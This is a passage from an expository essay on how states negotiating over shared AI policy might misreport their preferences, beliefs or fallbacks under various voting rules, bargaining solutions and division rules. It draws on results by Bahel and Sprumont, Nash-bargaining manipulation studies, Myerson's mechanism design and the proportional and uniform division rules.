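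A low average chance of manipulation offers little reassurance when only three governments are voting. Suppose each state votes for one of three options, the option with the most votes wins, and the option called Middle wins if all three tie. If all rankings are equally likely, some state can gain by voting for an option other than its favourite in one case out of six. But in most of the other cases at least two states have the same favourite, which leaves little to negotiate. When all three favourites differ, some state can gain in three cases out of four. Governments also care less about the average over random rankings than about whether one of them can manipulate the particular vote they face, which they can work out in advance.

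Secrecy could make strategic misrepresentation harder. As the previous section showed, a state that misjudges its partners may hurt itself by exaggerating. Shah lists limiting information about other votes as a possible defence. In a negotiation over AI, however, the parties would probably have argued for their positions in public for years, and several would have intelligence services to learn what others had kept private.

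His list also includes computational difficulty. Bartholdi and colleagues asked in 1989 whether a voting rule could make finding a successful lie NP-hard (roughly, no known method would be fast in every large case). Under many familiar rules, a simple method works. The voter puts the option it wants to elect in first place, then fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without stopping that option from winning. In Shah's Borda example with four options, a voter does this by moving the strongest rival to last place, which turns a defeat by 8 points to 7 into a win by 7 to 6.

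Under some voting rules, a state has no shortcut for finding the ballot that serves it best, but the search is hard only when there are many options. With three options, there are six possible rankings, and an official can try them all by hand. With ten, there are about 3.6 million, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

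## Rules that ask for stakes and credences together

A government bargaining over AI has private views about both values and facts. A rule that uses both could serve the states better, but it also gives each state two things to lie about. Bahel and Sprumont identified every rule under which no party can gain by lying about either one and which respects unanimity, meaning that it adopts any choice that all the parties like best.

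### Choosing a plan

In their model, the parties choose a plan that specifies an outcome for each contingency, meaning each way the uncertain facts may turn out, such as fast or slow AI progress. One plan might be "Strict if progress is fast, Permissive if it is slow", and another "Middle in either case". Each party reports how much it values every outcome and how probable it thinks every contingency is. It judges a plan by its expected value, using its own probabilities, so two parties can disagree about a plan because they value the outcomes differently or assign different probabilities to the contingencies.

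The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that a party might rank the available choices in any order. With three outcomes and two contingencies there are nine plans, but a state that likes Permissive best must rank "Permissive in either case" first. The same is true of the other two outcomes, so six of the nine plans can never come first. Hylland's theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns lotteries whose chances everyone agrees on. When states disagree about how likely fast progress is, each may care more about getting the outcome it wants in a different contingency, and a rule can use that difference.

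### Why a compromise still cannot win

Bahel and Sprumont first prove the top selection lemma. Under any strategyproof rule that respects unanimity, each contingency has one controlling party, and the group gets that party's favourite outcome if the contingency occurs. The parties' reported probabilities may affect who controls which contingencies, but their reported values may not. A state therefore can't gain by exaggerating its stakes, because the rule uses its reported values only to identify its favourite outcome.

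This is why no such rule could choose the compromise in the earlier example, which both parties valued at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 even though they had opposite favourites. If each party instead controls the contingency it considers 60% likely, each has an expected value of only 0.6.

The proof depends on what happens when a state swaps two neighbouring outcomes in its reported ranking. Suppose A ranks Permissive first and values Middle and Strict almost equally. It then cares almost entirely about the contingencies in which it gets Permissive. If swapping Middle and Strict in its report gave it Permissive in a more likely set of contingencies, it would misreport. If the swap gave it Permissive in a less likely set, a state whose true ranking was the swapped one would misreport in the other direction. So the swap can't change the contingencies in which the rule chooses Permissive. Bahel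 and Sprumont show that only the order of a state's values can matter, so this also holds when the values of Middle and Strict are far apart.

Suppose the rule chose Middle in some contingency when A and B had opposite rankings. Four sets of rankings, with A's and B's reported probabilities held fixed, then lead to a contradiction.

| | A's ranking | B's ranking | What the rule must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
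| 1 | Permissive, Middle, Strict | Strict, Middle, Permissive | Middle in at least one contingency |
| 2 | Permissive, Strict, Middle | Strict, Middle, Permissive | Permissive where row 1 has it, Strict everywhere else |
| 3 | Permissive, Middle, Strict | Strict, Permissive, Middle | Strict where row 1 has it, Permissive everywhere else |
| 4 | Permissive, Strict, Middle | Strict, Permissive, Middle | Both Permissive and Strict wherever row 1 has Middle |

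In row 2, A has swapped its lower two outcomes, which leaves Permissive where it was in row 1. Middle can't appear anywhere in row 2. If A also swapped Permissive and Strict, the places where Middle appears couldn't change, but both states would then rank Strict first and unanimity would require Strict everywhere. Row 3 follows in the same way, with the states' roles reversed. From row 2 to row 4, B swaps its lower two outcomes, so Strict must stay where row 2 has it. From row 3 to row 4, A swaps its lower two, so Permissive must stay where row 3 has it. Any contingency with Middle in row 1 would therefore need both Strict and Permissive in row 4, which is impossible.

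The states might instead require the plan to be efficient before the facts are known, meaning that no other plan would raise every state's expected value. As with Gibbard's lotteries, only dictatorship is both efficient in this sense and strategyproof.

### Three ways to assign control

In their main theorem, Bahel and Sprumont identify the assignments of control that keep the parties honest. Each assignment combines up to three kinds of parts, and two states facing two contingencies are enough to show how the parts work. As in the earlier example, A values Permissive, Middle and Strict at 10, 6 and 0, and B values them at 0, 6 and 10.

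The simplest part is a constant assignment, which fixes in advance which state controls the outcome in each contingency. State A might choose what happens if AI progress is fast, and state B what happens if it is slow. Neither can gain by misreporting its favourite outcome, since this would only give it a worse outcome in the contingency it controls.

In a bilaterally dictatorial assignment, one state picks from a fixed menu of contingencies and the other gets the rest. If A thinks slow progress is more likely, it takes control of that contingency and leaves fast progress to B. A wants its favourite outcome in the contingency it thinks more likely, so it has no reason to lie. B can't gain by lying either, because its probabilities don't affect the assignment. With three contingencies, the menu might let A take any two and leave B the third.

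A bilaterally consensual assignment starts from a default but lets the states trade. Suppose A is assigned fast progress by default and B slow progress. They swap only if A reports that slow progress is more likely and B reports that fast progress is more likely, so either state can block a swap it doesn't want.

The table gives the expected values, by each state's own probabilities, when A thinks fast progress has a 30% chance.

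| | B thinks fast progress 80% likely | B thinks fast progress 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: A controls fast, B controls slow | A 3, B 2 | A 3, B 8 |
| A picks a contingency | A 7, B 8 | A 7, B 2 |
| Swap by consent | A 7, B 8 | A 3, B 8 |
| Middle for certain | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 6 |

Both rules that use probabilities do better than Middle when the states disagree about the facts. If the states agree, one state does badly under any rule, and Middle would be the natural choice.

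These rules also remove the incentive to overstate confidence. When a parliament averages reported credences, a state that is 70% confident may gain by reporting 100%. These rules use only which contingency a state thinks is more likely, so reporting 70% has the same effect as reporting 100%.

A state's gain from a swap is (1 − 2*p*)(1 − *v*), where *p* is the probability it assigns to the contingency it starts with and *v* is the value it places on the other state's favourite, from 0 to 1. For A, with *p* at 0.3 and *v* at 0, the gain is 0.4, or 4 points on the 10-point scale. The gain depends on the two states having opposite expectations. In one of Bahel and Sprumont's examples, where a simple formula derives A's probability from B's, the expected gain is zero unless the two probabilities tend to move in opposite directions. Governments that read the same evidence about AI progress would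 probably revise their probabilities in the same direction, and would then have little to trade.

The value of such a gain is also debatable. A and B like the swap because they disagree about the facts, and at least one of them has misjudged the odds. *Compromise and strategyproof social choice under uncertainty* (Pianella, 2020) recounts Philippe Mongin's objection to this kind of agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity. A mediator who trusted neither state's forecast might reasonably prefer Middle, even though both states had voted for the gamble.

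### Allies and larger groups

Larger groups can combine these parts by dividing the contingencies into separate sets and using one part for each set. For example, A might choose between two contingencies and leave the other to B, while B and C hold two more that they may swap if both agree. States still gain nothing by lying, because a plan's expected value is the sum of what it yields in each set.

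However many states take part, the outcome in any one contingency can depend on the reports of at most two of them. Bahel and Sprumont show how a rule that breaks this limit can reward lying. Their example has three parties and three contingencies. A controls the contingency it calls most likely, B controls the next one in order, and C controls the one after that, with the first contingency following the third. Suppose A gives the contingencies probabilities of 52%, 12% and 36%, shares a favourite outcome with B, and values C's favourite at 0. If A is honest, it controls the first contingency and B the second, so A has a 64% chance of getting its favourite. If A claims that the third is most likely, it controls the third and B the first, which raises the chance to 88%.

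A strategyproof rule must therefore prevent a state from enlarging either its own share or the combined share of itself and its allies. This matters because governments often negotiate in blocs. If A and B are allies and A's choice can only move control between them, A cannot use that choice to enlarge their combined share.

### Dividing control over issues

The same mathematics can describe a problem with no uncertainty. Bahel and Sprumont imagine colleagues who must choose a weekday for a meeting in each of the next six weeks. The weeks replace the contingencies, and the importance each person attaches to a week replaces its probability. States could likewise choose a Permissive, Middle or Strict rule for each of several uses of a shared AI, such as medicine, finance and defence. By the theorem, one state must then control each use. A state's report of which uses matter most to it can affect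 who controls them, but its report of how much it likes a compromise cannot.

A rule that fixes the terms of a trade in advance gives states a limited way to report stakes honestly. If state A starts with control over medicine but cares more about defence, and state B starts with control over defence but cares more about medicine, they can swap. Neither can get better terms by bluffing, because the rule has already set them.

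Fixed terms also rule out some good deals. In the earlier vote-trading example, computing power was worth 10 to each state, and inspections were worth 2 to A and 6 to B. Without a deal, A expected 6 and B expected 8, and an honest trade of votes raised these to 7 and 9. If each motion must instead be under one state's full control, every division leaves one state worse off than it expected to be without a deal. If A controls computing power and B controls inspections, A gets 10 and B gets 6. If they swap, A gets 2 and B gets 10. If one state controls both motions, the other gets nothing.

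For two parties, dividing control is mathematically the same as dividing indivisible items without payments. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2017) independently identifies all the strategyproof rules for that problem, assuming that a party values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items and that the rule gives out every item. These rules let the parties pick from fixed menus and make fixed exchanges that benefit both, much like the components of the rules that Bahel and Sprumont describe.

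Amanatidis and colleagues also show how unfair the results can be. Under any such rule, for each item there is one party that can always get it by reporting that it is worth more than all the other items combined. Suppose A has this power over defence, one of ten items. A values defence at 10 and each of the other nine at 1, while B values defence at 1,000 and the others at 1 each. A gets defence, so B gets at most 9 of its total value of 1,009, less than 1%. Giving defence to B and the rest to A would have given B 99% of its total and A 47%.

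More modest guarantees are possible, but they weaken as the number of issues grows. One standard is the value a party could guarantee itself by splitting the items into two bundles and receiving the one it valued less. With ten items, no strategyproof rule can guarantee both parties more than a fifth of that value. Letting one party choose a single item and giving the other nine to its partner achieves this bound. This rule depends only on which item the first party likes best, so asking about the size of the stakes does not improve the guarantee.

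With more than two parties, dividing private items is no longer equivalent to dividing control over a shared AI. A party that gives up a private item doesn't care who receives it, so the rotating rule that A manipulated above would be strategyproof for private items. But when A gives up control over a shared AI, it has to live with whatever the next state chooses. For private items, Amanatidis and colleagues describe a wide family of strategyproof rules for larger groups, but the family doesn't include every such rule, and they leave a full description as an open problem.

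### When options or values differ

All of this assumes that the same outcomes are available in every contingency, but often they won't be. Suppose the states could run separate AI systems instead of a shared one, but only if progress were slow enough to give them time to build them. A likes separate systems best and Middle second, and B likes Middle best. A thinks fast progress is likelier, and the rule gives A control of whichever contingency it says is likelier. If A is honest, it controls fast progress and chooses Middle, while B controls slow progress and also chooses Middle. If A claims that slow progress is likelier, B still chooses Middle for fast progress, but A gets separate systems for slow progress, which it prefers to the honest result.

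State A lies because control is worth little to it in contingencies where the states already agree on the best available outcome. Under Bahel and Sprumont's second theorem, reported probabilities can affect control only among contingencies with identical sets of outcomes, which removes this incentive to lie. If every contingency has a different set, the states must fix control in advance.

This is a serious limitation for states dividing control over issues, because real issues rarely offer the same choices. A ceiling on computing power, for example, involves different options from inspections. If two governments agreed about the ceiling but not about inspections, each would want to control inspections and would claim that inspections mattered more, whatever it really thought. With at least three options on each issue, a rule that respects unanimity could be strategyproof only if it ignored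 those claims.

A related problem arises when values depend on the facts. The model requires a state to give each outcome the same value in every contingency, but a government may want a strict rule only if progress is fast. If it asks to control that contingency, it might think fast progress is likely, or it might care more about the rule in that case. Bahel and Sprumont note that once values can vary freely between contingencies, only constant assignments remain, by an earlier theorem of Le Breton and Sen. A could then choose Strict for fast progress and Permissive for slow, but its probabilities would have no influence.

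The model also assumes that the parties can combine any outcome in one contingency with any outcome in another. Bahel and Sprumont's counterexample is home insurance, where a couple can't collect after a fire without paying the premium in a year with no fire. Safety inspections may work similarly. If inspectors need years of training, a plan to have them only if progress turns out to be fast may be impossible.

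Finally, the parties in the model cannot influence which contingency occurs. But governments can influence the speed of AI progress, and a state that controlled the rule that applies if progress is fast would have a reason to speed it up. The states could avoid this by tying control to an unrelated event, such as Bahel and Sprumont's horse race. This would also make it more plausible that their values don't depend on the result. But governments are unlikely to disagree much about a horse race, so they would gain little from swapping control.

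### Treating the states equally

Someone must decide which state starts with control of which contingency, and the rule can't treat all states alike. Under an anonymous rule, exchanging two states' reports never changes the outcome. Bahel and Sprumont's theorems imply that no strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is anonymous. A lottery that gives every state an equal chance of being dictator meets all three conditions, but it relies on chances that everyone accepts. The states could also draw lots for their roles before reporting anything. This would make the procedure fair before the draw, but it would still favour some states afterwards.

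Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, keeps equal treatment and weakens unanimity instead. He requires the rule to choose a plan if every party likes it best among the plans made from outcomes that the rule could produce in each contingency. Every rule that meets the three conditions divides the contingencies into groups. In each group, the rule either fixes the outcomes in advance or lets the parties decide between two preselected options.

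The simplest such vote uses a quota. For example, Strict might replace Middle if at least six of ten states preferred it. One of the two options can be a compromise, so Middle can win even if no state likes it best.

Other kinds of vote also use the states' probabilities. In an example adapted from Bahel, ten states choose between Middle and Strict for both fast and slow progress. If at least seven prefer Strict, it applies in both cases, and if at most three do, Middle applies in both. If four to six do, all ten vote again on whether to have Strict for fast progress and Middle for slow, or the reverse. The first plan needs six votes. Each state votes for the plan that gives it its preferred option in the case it thinks more likely, so the result reflects values and beliefs without giving any state a special role.

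Bahel also describes a rule for three or more contingencies that lets the lone supporter of an option choose where that option applies. The rule is still anonymous, because any state could turn out to be the lone supporter. His fourth and most complicated kind of rule holds different votes depending on how many states support each option. Under all of these rules, no group of states can benefit every member by coordinating false reports, which helps protect against negotiating blocs.

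The drawback, as with the earlier vote between two fixed lotteries, is that the states must first negotiate over the options, and a poor choice can lock in a bad compromise. One two-party rule that Pianella describes chooses the compromise unless both parties prefer a particular alternative. In the example, it would adopt Middle unless both states preferred Permissive. If A and B had opposite favourites and each valued Middle at only 0.01, they would still get Middle, although dividing control might have given each an expected value above 0.5.

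### Making honesty easy to recognise

A government will report honestly only if it understands that lying can't help. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) applies a stricter standard that the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. Honesty is obviously best if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. Among the rules in Bahel and Sprumont's original model, only dictatorship meets this standard.

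Even a constant assignment fails. Suppose A controls fast progress, which it thinks is 40% likely, and must report before B does. If A honestly names Permissive, B might choose Strict for slow progress, giving A an expected value of 4. If A instead names Middle, B might choose Permissive for slow progress, giving A 8.4. B's choice doesn't depend on A's report, so lying would only hurt A. But to see this, A has to compare the two reports with B's choice held fixed. A foreign ministry can easily make that comparison, though it may find it harder to convince a suspicious legislature that hiding the country's real position gains nothing.

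## What bargaining solutions yield when every state misreports

The strategyproof rules described so far mostly keep states honest by giving up on compromise. Another approach is to keep the compromise, expect every state to misreport, and work out what agreement their reports will produce. Economists have done this for bargaining solutions, which are formulas that choose an agreement based on each party's utility and what it gets if the talks fail. A party's utility is a number for how much it values each outcome, including gambles.

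The best-known formula, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose states A and B must divide one unit of computing capacity on a shared AI. Each gets nothing without a deal, and each values a share in proportion to its size. If A's share is *x*, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is one half. If A multiplies its stated values by ten, the product becomes 10*x*(1 − *x*), which is still largest when *x* is one half. A therefore gains nothing by reporting bigger numbers, although doing so won it the vote when the states added up their scores.

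A state can still profit by misreporting the shape of its utility or the value of its fallback. If the formula gives more weight to states with more credence in their own values, a state can also profit by misreporting its credence.

### Claiming to be less cautious

Suppose A's true utility is the square root of its share, so the first units matter more to it than the last. This also makes A risk-averse, so it would rather have half the capacity for certain than toss a coin for all of it. B's utility is proportional to its share. If both are honest, the product of their utilities is √*x*(1 − *x*), which peaks when A gets one third. If A claims that its utility is also proportional to its share, it gets one half. Its true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, while B's falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

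The lie works because the Nash solution depends on how much a state would gain from a slightly larger share compared with what it would lose if the talks collapsed. A cautious state would gain little and lose much, so it gets less. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that the more risk-averse a bargainer is, the better its opponent does. Rausser and Simon (2016) recount in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that the result also holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the example, this solution gives A 38% of the capacity if A is honest, and again one half if A claims linear utility.

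Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargaining in which both parties can lie about their preferences for a single good but can't claim to enjoy risk. Each party does best by claiming linear utility, whatever the other does, so they split the good equally. The table shows the shares if both states really have square-root utility.

| | B is honest | B claims linear utility |
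|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/3, B 2/3 |
| A claims linear utility | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |

If both states lie, they get the same shares as if both had been honest, but a state that is honest while the other lies loses a third of its share. The lies don't always cancel out. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, uses an example equivalent to the first one above and points out that the equal split favours the party that was able to lie. B had nothing to exaggerate because its utility was already linear.

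Gómez also sees no reason why a party willing to lie would refrain from claiming to enjoy risk. In his model, such claims can leave the formula without a workable compromise, and a coin toss then decides who gets everything. In the example, if such claims are allowed, A could end up with any share from a quarter to a half, and a state that could commit to a claim first could choose the share. If B went first, it could hold A to a quarter, which is worth no more to A than the coin toss. If A claims that its utility is the square of its share and B claims the cube, the coin decides, and neither can do better by changing its claim alone. Each then expects a utility of 0.5, less than either would have had if both had been honest.

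A similar lie works when the states choose among fixed options, provided they can agree on lotteries. Suppose A and B from the three-state example bargain without C, and failure is worth 0 to both. Honest reports give Middle, which is worth 6 to each. If A claims to value Middle at only 4.1, the Nash solution gives Permissive a 15% chance and Middle 85%. A's true expected value rises to 6.6 and B's falls to 5.1. But if B also claims to value Middle at 4.1, a coin toss between Permissive and Strict has a higher reported value for both states than Middle does. The Nash solution is then the coin toss, which is worth 5 to each.

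A state may need only to understate its fear of breakdown, rather than misrepresent its whole attitude to risk. Rausser and Simon show that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every gamble and still get better terms, as long as it is less afraid of gambles that might end in breakdown or in something nearly as bad.

In some negotiations, a party can gain by seeming more cautious than it is. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. The more such a party dislikes risk, the better the terms it needs before it will sign. A joint AI project that might end in a serious accident carries this risk, so a state invited to join one could get better terms by exaggerating its fear of accidents. Its partners would find it hard to correct for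 misrepresentation if they didn't know whether the state was likely to overstate or understate that fear.

### Adding up normalised utilities

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give axioms that lead to a different formula. It applies the range normalisation described earlier, scaling each state's utility from 0 to 1, and picks the outcome with the highest total utility. An honest A with square-root utility then gets only a quarter of the capacity, because B values each unit beyond that more than A does.

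The most profitable lie is also different. Suppose A claims that its utility rises steadily until it has 90% of the capacity and then stops rising. Each unit up to that point appears worth slightly more to A than to B, so A gets 90%. The same claim would get A only half under the Nash solution, which guarantees each party at least half the highest utility it reports. B can protect itself by claiming that it needs exactly half the capacity and has no use for more. A then can't get more than half, whatever risk-averse utility it reports. If both states make this claim, they split the capacity equally and neither can gain by changing its report. But a state that honestly reported linear utility would lose almost everything to a strategic partner, so the Nash solution is much safer for honest states.

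### Overstating the fallback

Now suppose both states have linear utility and each could build its own system worth 0.3 of the shared one. The Nash solution gives each state its fallback plus half of what remains, so honest states get 0.5 each. If A overstates its fallback by 0.2, claiming 0.5, only 0.2 appears to remain, and A gets 0.5 plus half of that, or 0.6. In general, a state gains half of the amount by which it overstates its fallback.

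B can restore the equal split by claiming 0.5 too, but the stated fallbacks then add up to the whole unit. If either state claims more, a deal appears to offer no gain, and each is left with 0.3. If states can't claim to enjoy risk, they can exaggerate their tolerance for it only as far as linear utility, but they can exaggerate their fallbacks until the talks break down. Any division that gives each state at least 0.3 can result, depending on who claims what. The talks can also fail permanently. If both states claim 0.8, A could rescue the deal only by lowering its claim to 0.2 or less, and it would then get at most 0.2, less than the 0.3 it gets without a deal.

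The states could set fallbacks by formula instead of asking each other for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this problem because moral theories have no real fallbacks. They suggest, among other options, using the worst available outcome for each party. This would let states manipulate the agenda. If A proposed a rule that was worth nothing to itself and −0.2 to B, neither state would want it, but B's fallback would drop by 0.2 and A's share would rise by 0.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend counting only Pareto-efficient options, which would prevent this.

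### Credence as bargaining weight

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt the Nash solution to moral uncertainty by raising each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, then maximizing the product. With a resource split between two theories, linear utilities and fallbacks of zero, the product is *x*<sup>*p*</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>1 − *p*</sup>, where *x* is the first theory's share and *p* is the credence in it. The product is largest when *x* equals *p*, so a theory with 60% credence gets 60% of the resource.

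If states used this formula and took A's weight from its own report, A could raise its share of capacity from 60% to 80% by reporting 80% confidence instead of 60%. Each percentage point of overstated confidence would add a percentage point to its share. Averaging the two states' reports, as in the earlier example, would only halve this gain.

Verifying credences wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport, because fallbacks can affect the outcome more than credences do. Suppose A has 99% of the weight and values its own favourite rule at 1,001, B's favourite at 1,000 and failure at 0. B has 1% of the weight and values its own favourite at 1 and both A's favourite and failure at 0. The formula selects B's favourite, because B would gain nothing from A's favourite, while A gives up only about a thousandth of its gain by accepting B's. A state with little weight therefore has a strong reason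 to claim it would rather let the talks fail than accept its partner's terms.

The outcome also depends on whether the states bargain over issues separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine two equally credible theories that disagree on two issues, each with more at stake on a different one. If the formula settles the issues separately, it yields a coin toss on each. If it settles them together, each theory prevails on the issue where it has more at stake. As in vote trading, settling issues together would help honest states but give others a reason to misstate which issue mattered most to them.

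### How false reports can lead to a fair market

When there are several goods to divide, a state can lie about which goods it wants as well as about its attitude to risk. Surprisingly, the result can be better than these examples suggest.

Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of computing capacity and one unit of data. A cares twice as much about capacity as about data, and B the reverse. If *c* and *d* are the amounts of capacity and data a state receives, B's utility is *c*<sup>1/3</sup>*d*<sup>2/3</sup>. A is also risk-averse, so its utility is the square root of *c*<sup>2/3</sup>*d*<sup>1/3</sup>. If both states report honestly, the Nash solution gives A half the capacity and a fifth of the data.

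Suppose both states falsely claim that capacity and data are perfect substitutes, with every unit worth the same. According to these reports, every division that gives each state one unit in total is equally good. One such division gives A two thirds of the capacity and one third of the data, and gives B the rest.

If the states settle on that division, neither can gain by changing its report. B's reported utility for everything is 2, and the Nash solution guarantees it half of that, so B always gets at least one unit in total. A can therefore never get more than one unit, and the mixture of two thirds and one third is the best single unit it could have. The same is true of B. The false reports have the same effect as a market in which each state starts with half of everything and can trade capacity for data one for one.

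In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) proved that, under a class of two-party bargaining solutions that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, any division that a market with equal incomes would produce from the parties' true preferences is an equilibrium of the reporting game. This means that neither party could gain by changing its report alone. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) extended the result to relative utilitarianism with any number of parties, and gave conditions under which every equilibrium without random reports produces such a division.

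This outcome is good by the states' true preferences, because no other division would be better for both and each could have chosen the other's bundle. But A benefits only if it misreports too. If A alone were honest, it would do no better than half the capacity and a fifth of the data. That division is already efficient, and B would lie only to get something better for itself, which would leave A worse off.

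In practice, the states also have to find the right price and, because their reports leave many divisions tied, some way of picking the right division. In the theory, each party names a division along with its utility. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, suggests that a planner could steer the parties towards a market outcome by allowing only linear reports, which in the example would mean asking each state only how much data it would exchange for a unit of capacity. Without such a limit, Kıbrıs warns, manipulation can lead to inefficient outcomes.

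Kıbrıs extends the theory to parties that already own different amounts of each good, and to any bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than its fallback. With more than two parties, he needs an extra condition, interiority, which means that each party prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one of them. He also assumes that everyone can see what the others own, and notes that parties could misreport this as well if it were hidden. Governments that keep their chip stocks secret could therefore misreport them.

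### Paying for something everyone shares

Some of what states would bargain over can't be divided. Safety research, for example, could protect every state at once, so they would have to agree on how much to fund and who should pay. A Lindahl allocation is the equivalent of a market outcome for such goods. Each state pays its own price per unit, the prices add up to the full cost, and at those prices every state wants the same amount. Kıbrıs proves that any Lindahl allocation for the true preferences can result from false reports.

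But the result can be much worse, even with two states. Suppose each values the first units of research at 60% of their cost, so both could gain by sharing the bill. If each claims to value them at only 10%, the claims don't cover the cost and no research takes place. Neither state gains by changing its report alone, because the other will pay no more than the 10% it claimed. The state would have to pay the remaining 90% for something it values at 60%.

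The interiority assumption rules out this failure because it implies that a state would pay almost any price to avoid having no research at all. That may be reasonable for food or water, but governments have often accepted very little of a shared good when they hoped others would pay for it. I therefore expect the favourable theorem to be a poor guide to joint funding of AI safety.

### Making honesty part of the bargain

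A designer can also limit the bargaining to agreements that leave no reason to lie, as Myerson (1979) did in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*. The parties bargain over plans that specify an outcome for each combination of reports. The plans must be Bayesian incentive-compatible, meaning that no party can gain on average by lying if its beliefs about the others are correct and the others are honest. Myerson then applied a generalised Nash solution to these plans.

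Under the revelation principle, any outcome that states would reach by lying in predictable ways can also be reached with honest reports. If a procedure leads each state to lie predictably, a mediator could instead collect honest reports, work out what lies the states would have told, and carry out the outcome those lies would have produced. No state could gain by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already uses the lie that serves that state best. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several researchers, including Myerson, later extended it independently.

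Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses a sale to illustrate what parties give up to get honesty. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $20 or $100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. A seller at $80 or a buyer at $20 is strong because it can easily walk away. The others are weak. Both sides can gain from a trade unless both are strong.

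Splitting the difference between the reported values would be efficient if both sides were honest. But a weak seller who expects an honest buyer makes $30 on average by telling the truth and $45 by claiming to be strong. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side always claims to be strong and the other is honest. In the third, each side lies 60% of the time when it is weak.

A mediator can make honesty the best strategy by letting some trades fail. Suppose two weak parties always trade at $50. When a weak party meets a strong one, they trade with probability *q*, and the weak party makes a profit of *y* if they do. A weak party then expects ½*qy* + 25 from honesty and ½*q*(100 − *y*) from lying, so honesty is best if *q* is at most 25/(50 − *y*). The strong party will refuse to trade at a loss, so *y* can't exceed $20. Trade is therefore most likely when *y* is $20 and *q* is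 5/6.

| | Chance of a trade | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, both honest (not an equilibrium) | 75% | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Split the difference, only the seller lies | 50% | $25 | $5 |
| Split the difference, both sometimes lie | 36% | $10 | $10 |
| Honest plan with the most trade | 67% | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Generalised Nash solution | 50% | $15 | $15 |

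The honest plan with the most trade loses only about 5% of the possible gains, compared with 43% when both sides lie, but it gives strong parties nothing. The last row shows the solution from *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984), which extends the Nash solution to parties with private information. It gives a strong party the whole gain from trading with a weak one, but such trades happen only half the time. A state with a good fallback would be more likely to accept this plan, and the greater risk of failure stops other states from posing as strong. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that some loss is unavoidable in a broad class of such sales without outside subsidies.

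Governments would find such plans hard to carry out. The mediator must let some deals fail even when the reports show that both sides would gain, and the states would be tempted to reopen the talks afterwards. The reports must also stay secret until both are in, because a state that spied on its partner's report could gain by lying. Under the plan with the most trade, a weak seller that knew the buyer had admitted to being weak would earn $66.67 on average by lying and $50 by being honest.

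Proposing a plan can reveal private information. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* gives an example in which only the seller knows whether an object is worth $5 or $10 to the buyer. Without that knowledge, the buyer would pay up to $7, the object's average value. A seller with the $5 object would like to demand $7, but a seller with the $10 object would prefer a different plan. The demand would therefore suggest that the object was worth only $5, and the buyer would refuse. A state offering access to an AI model that its partners couldn't test would face the same difficulty.

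The value lost in getting parties to report honestly also depends on who owns what at the start. If the party who values Myerson's object at $20 or $100 owned it first, the mediator could propose a price of $50. Both parties would accept exactly when trade was worthwhile, and neither would have reason to lie. States setting up a shared AI could in principle choose the initial rights to its capacity with this in mind, though negotiating over those rights would also give them reason to misrepresent.

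## Division rules that do not reward larger claims

Bargaining formulas require information about how much each state values every outcome. When states are dividing something measurable, such as time on a shared AI, a rule can instead use a single number from each state, the amount it needs.

Suppose states A, B and C share 100 units of computing power and truly need 20, 50 and 60. Their needs total 130, so at least one state must get less than it needs. Each state is worse off the further its share falls below its need. No state wants more than it needs, because each pays running costs in proportion to its share.

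### Proportional division

Proportional division cuts every claim by the same percentage. If all three states are honest, A gets 15.4 units, B gets 38.5 and C gets 46.2. But if C claims 105, the claims add up to 175 and C gets the 60 it needs, while A falls to 11.4 and B to 28.6.

A and B can inflate their claims too. If nothing limits the claims, the contest never settles, because at least one state always has less than it needs and can get enough by claiming more. If no claim may exceed 100, it settles once B and C claim 100 each and A claims 50. A then has the 20 units it needs, while B and C get 40 each and can't claim more.

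Proportional division does prevent claimants from gaining by splitting or merging. If C registered two national laboratories as separate claimants needing 30 units each, they would get 23.1 each, still 46.2 in total. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) proved in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* that, with at least three potential claimants, proportional division is the only rule that hands out the full amount, never awards a negative share, and gives any two claimants the same total whether they apply separately or together.

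### The uniform rule

*The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) studies the uniform rule, which removes the reason to inflate a claim. When claims exceed the available amount, the rule gives each state the smaller of its claim and a common cap, which is set so that the shares add up to the available amount.

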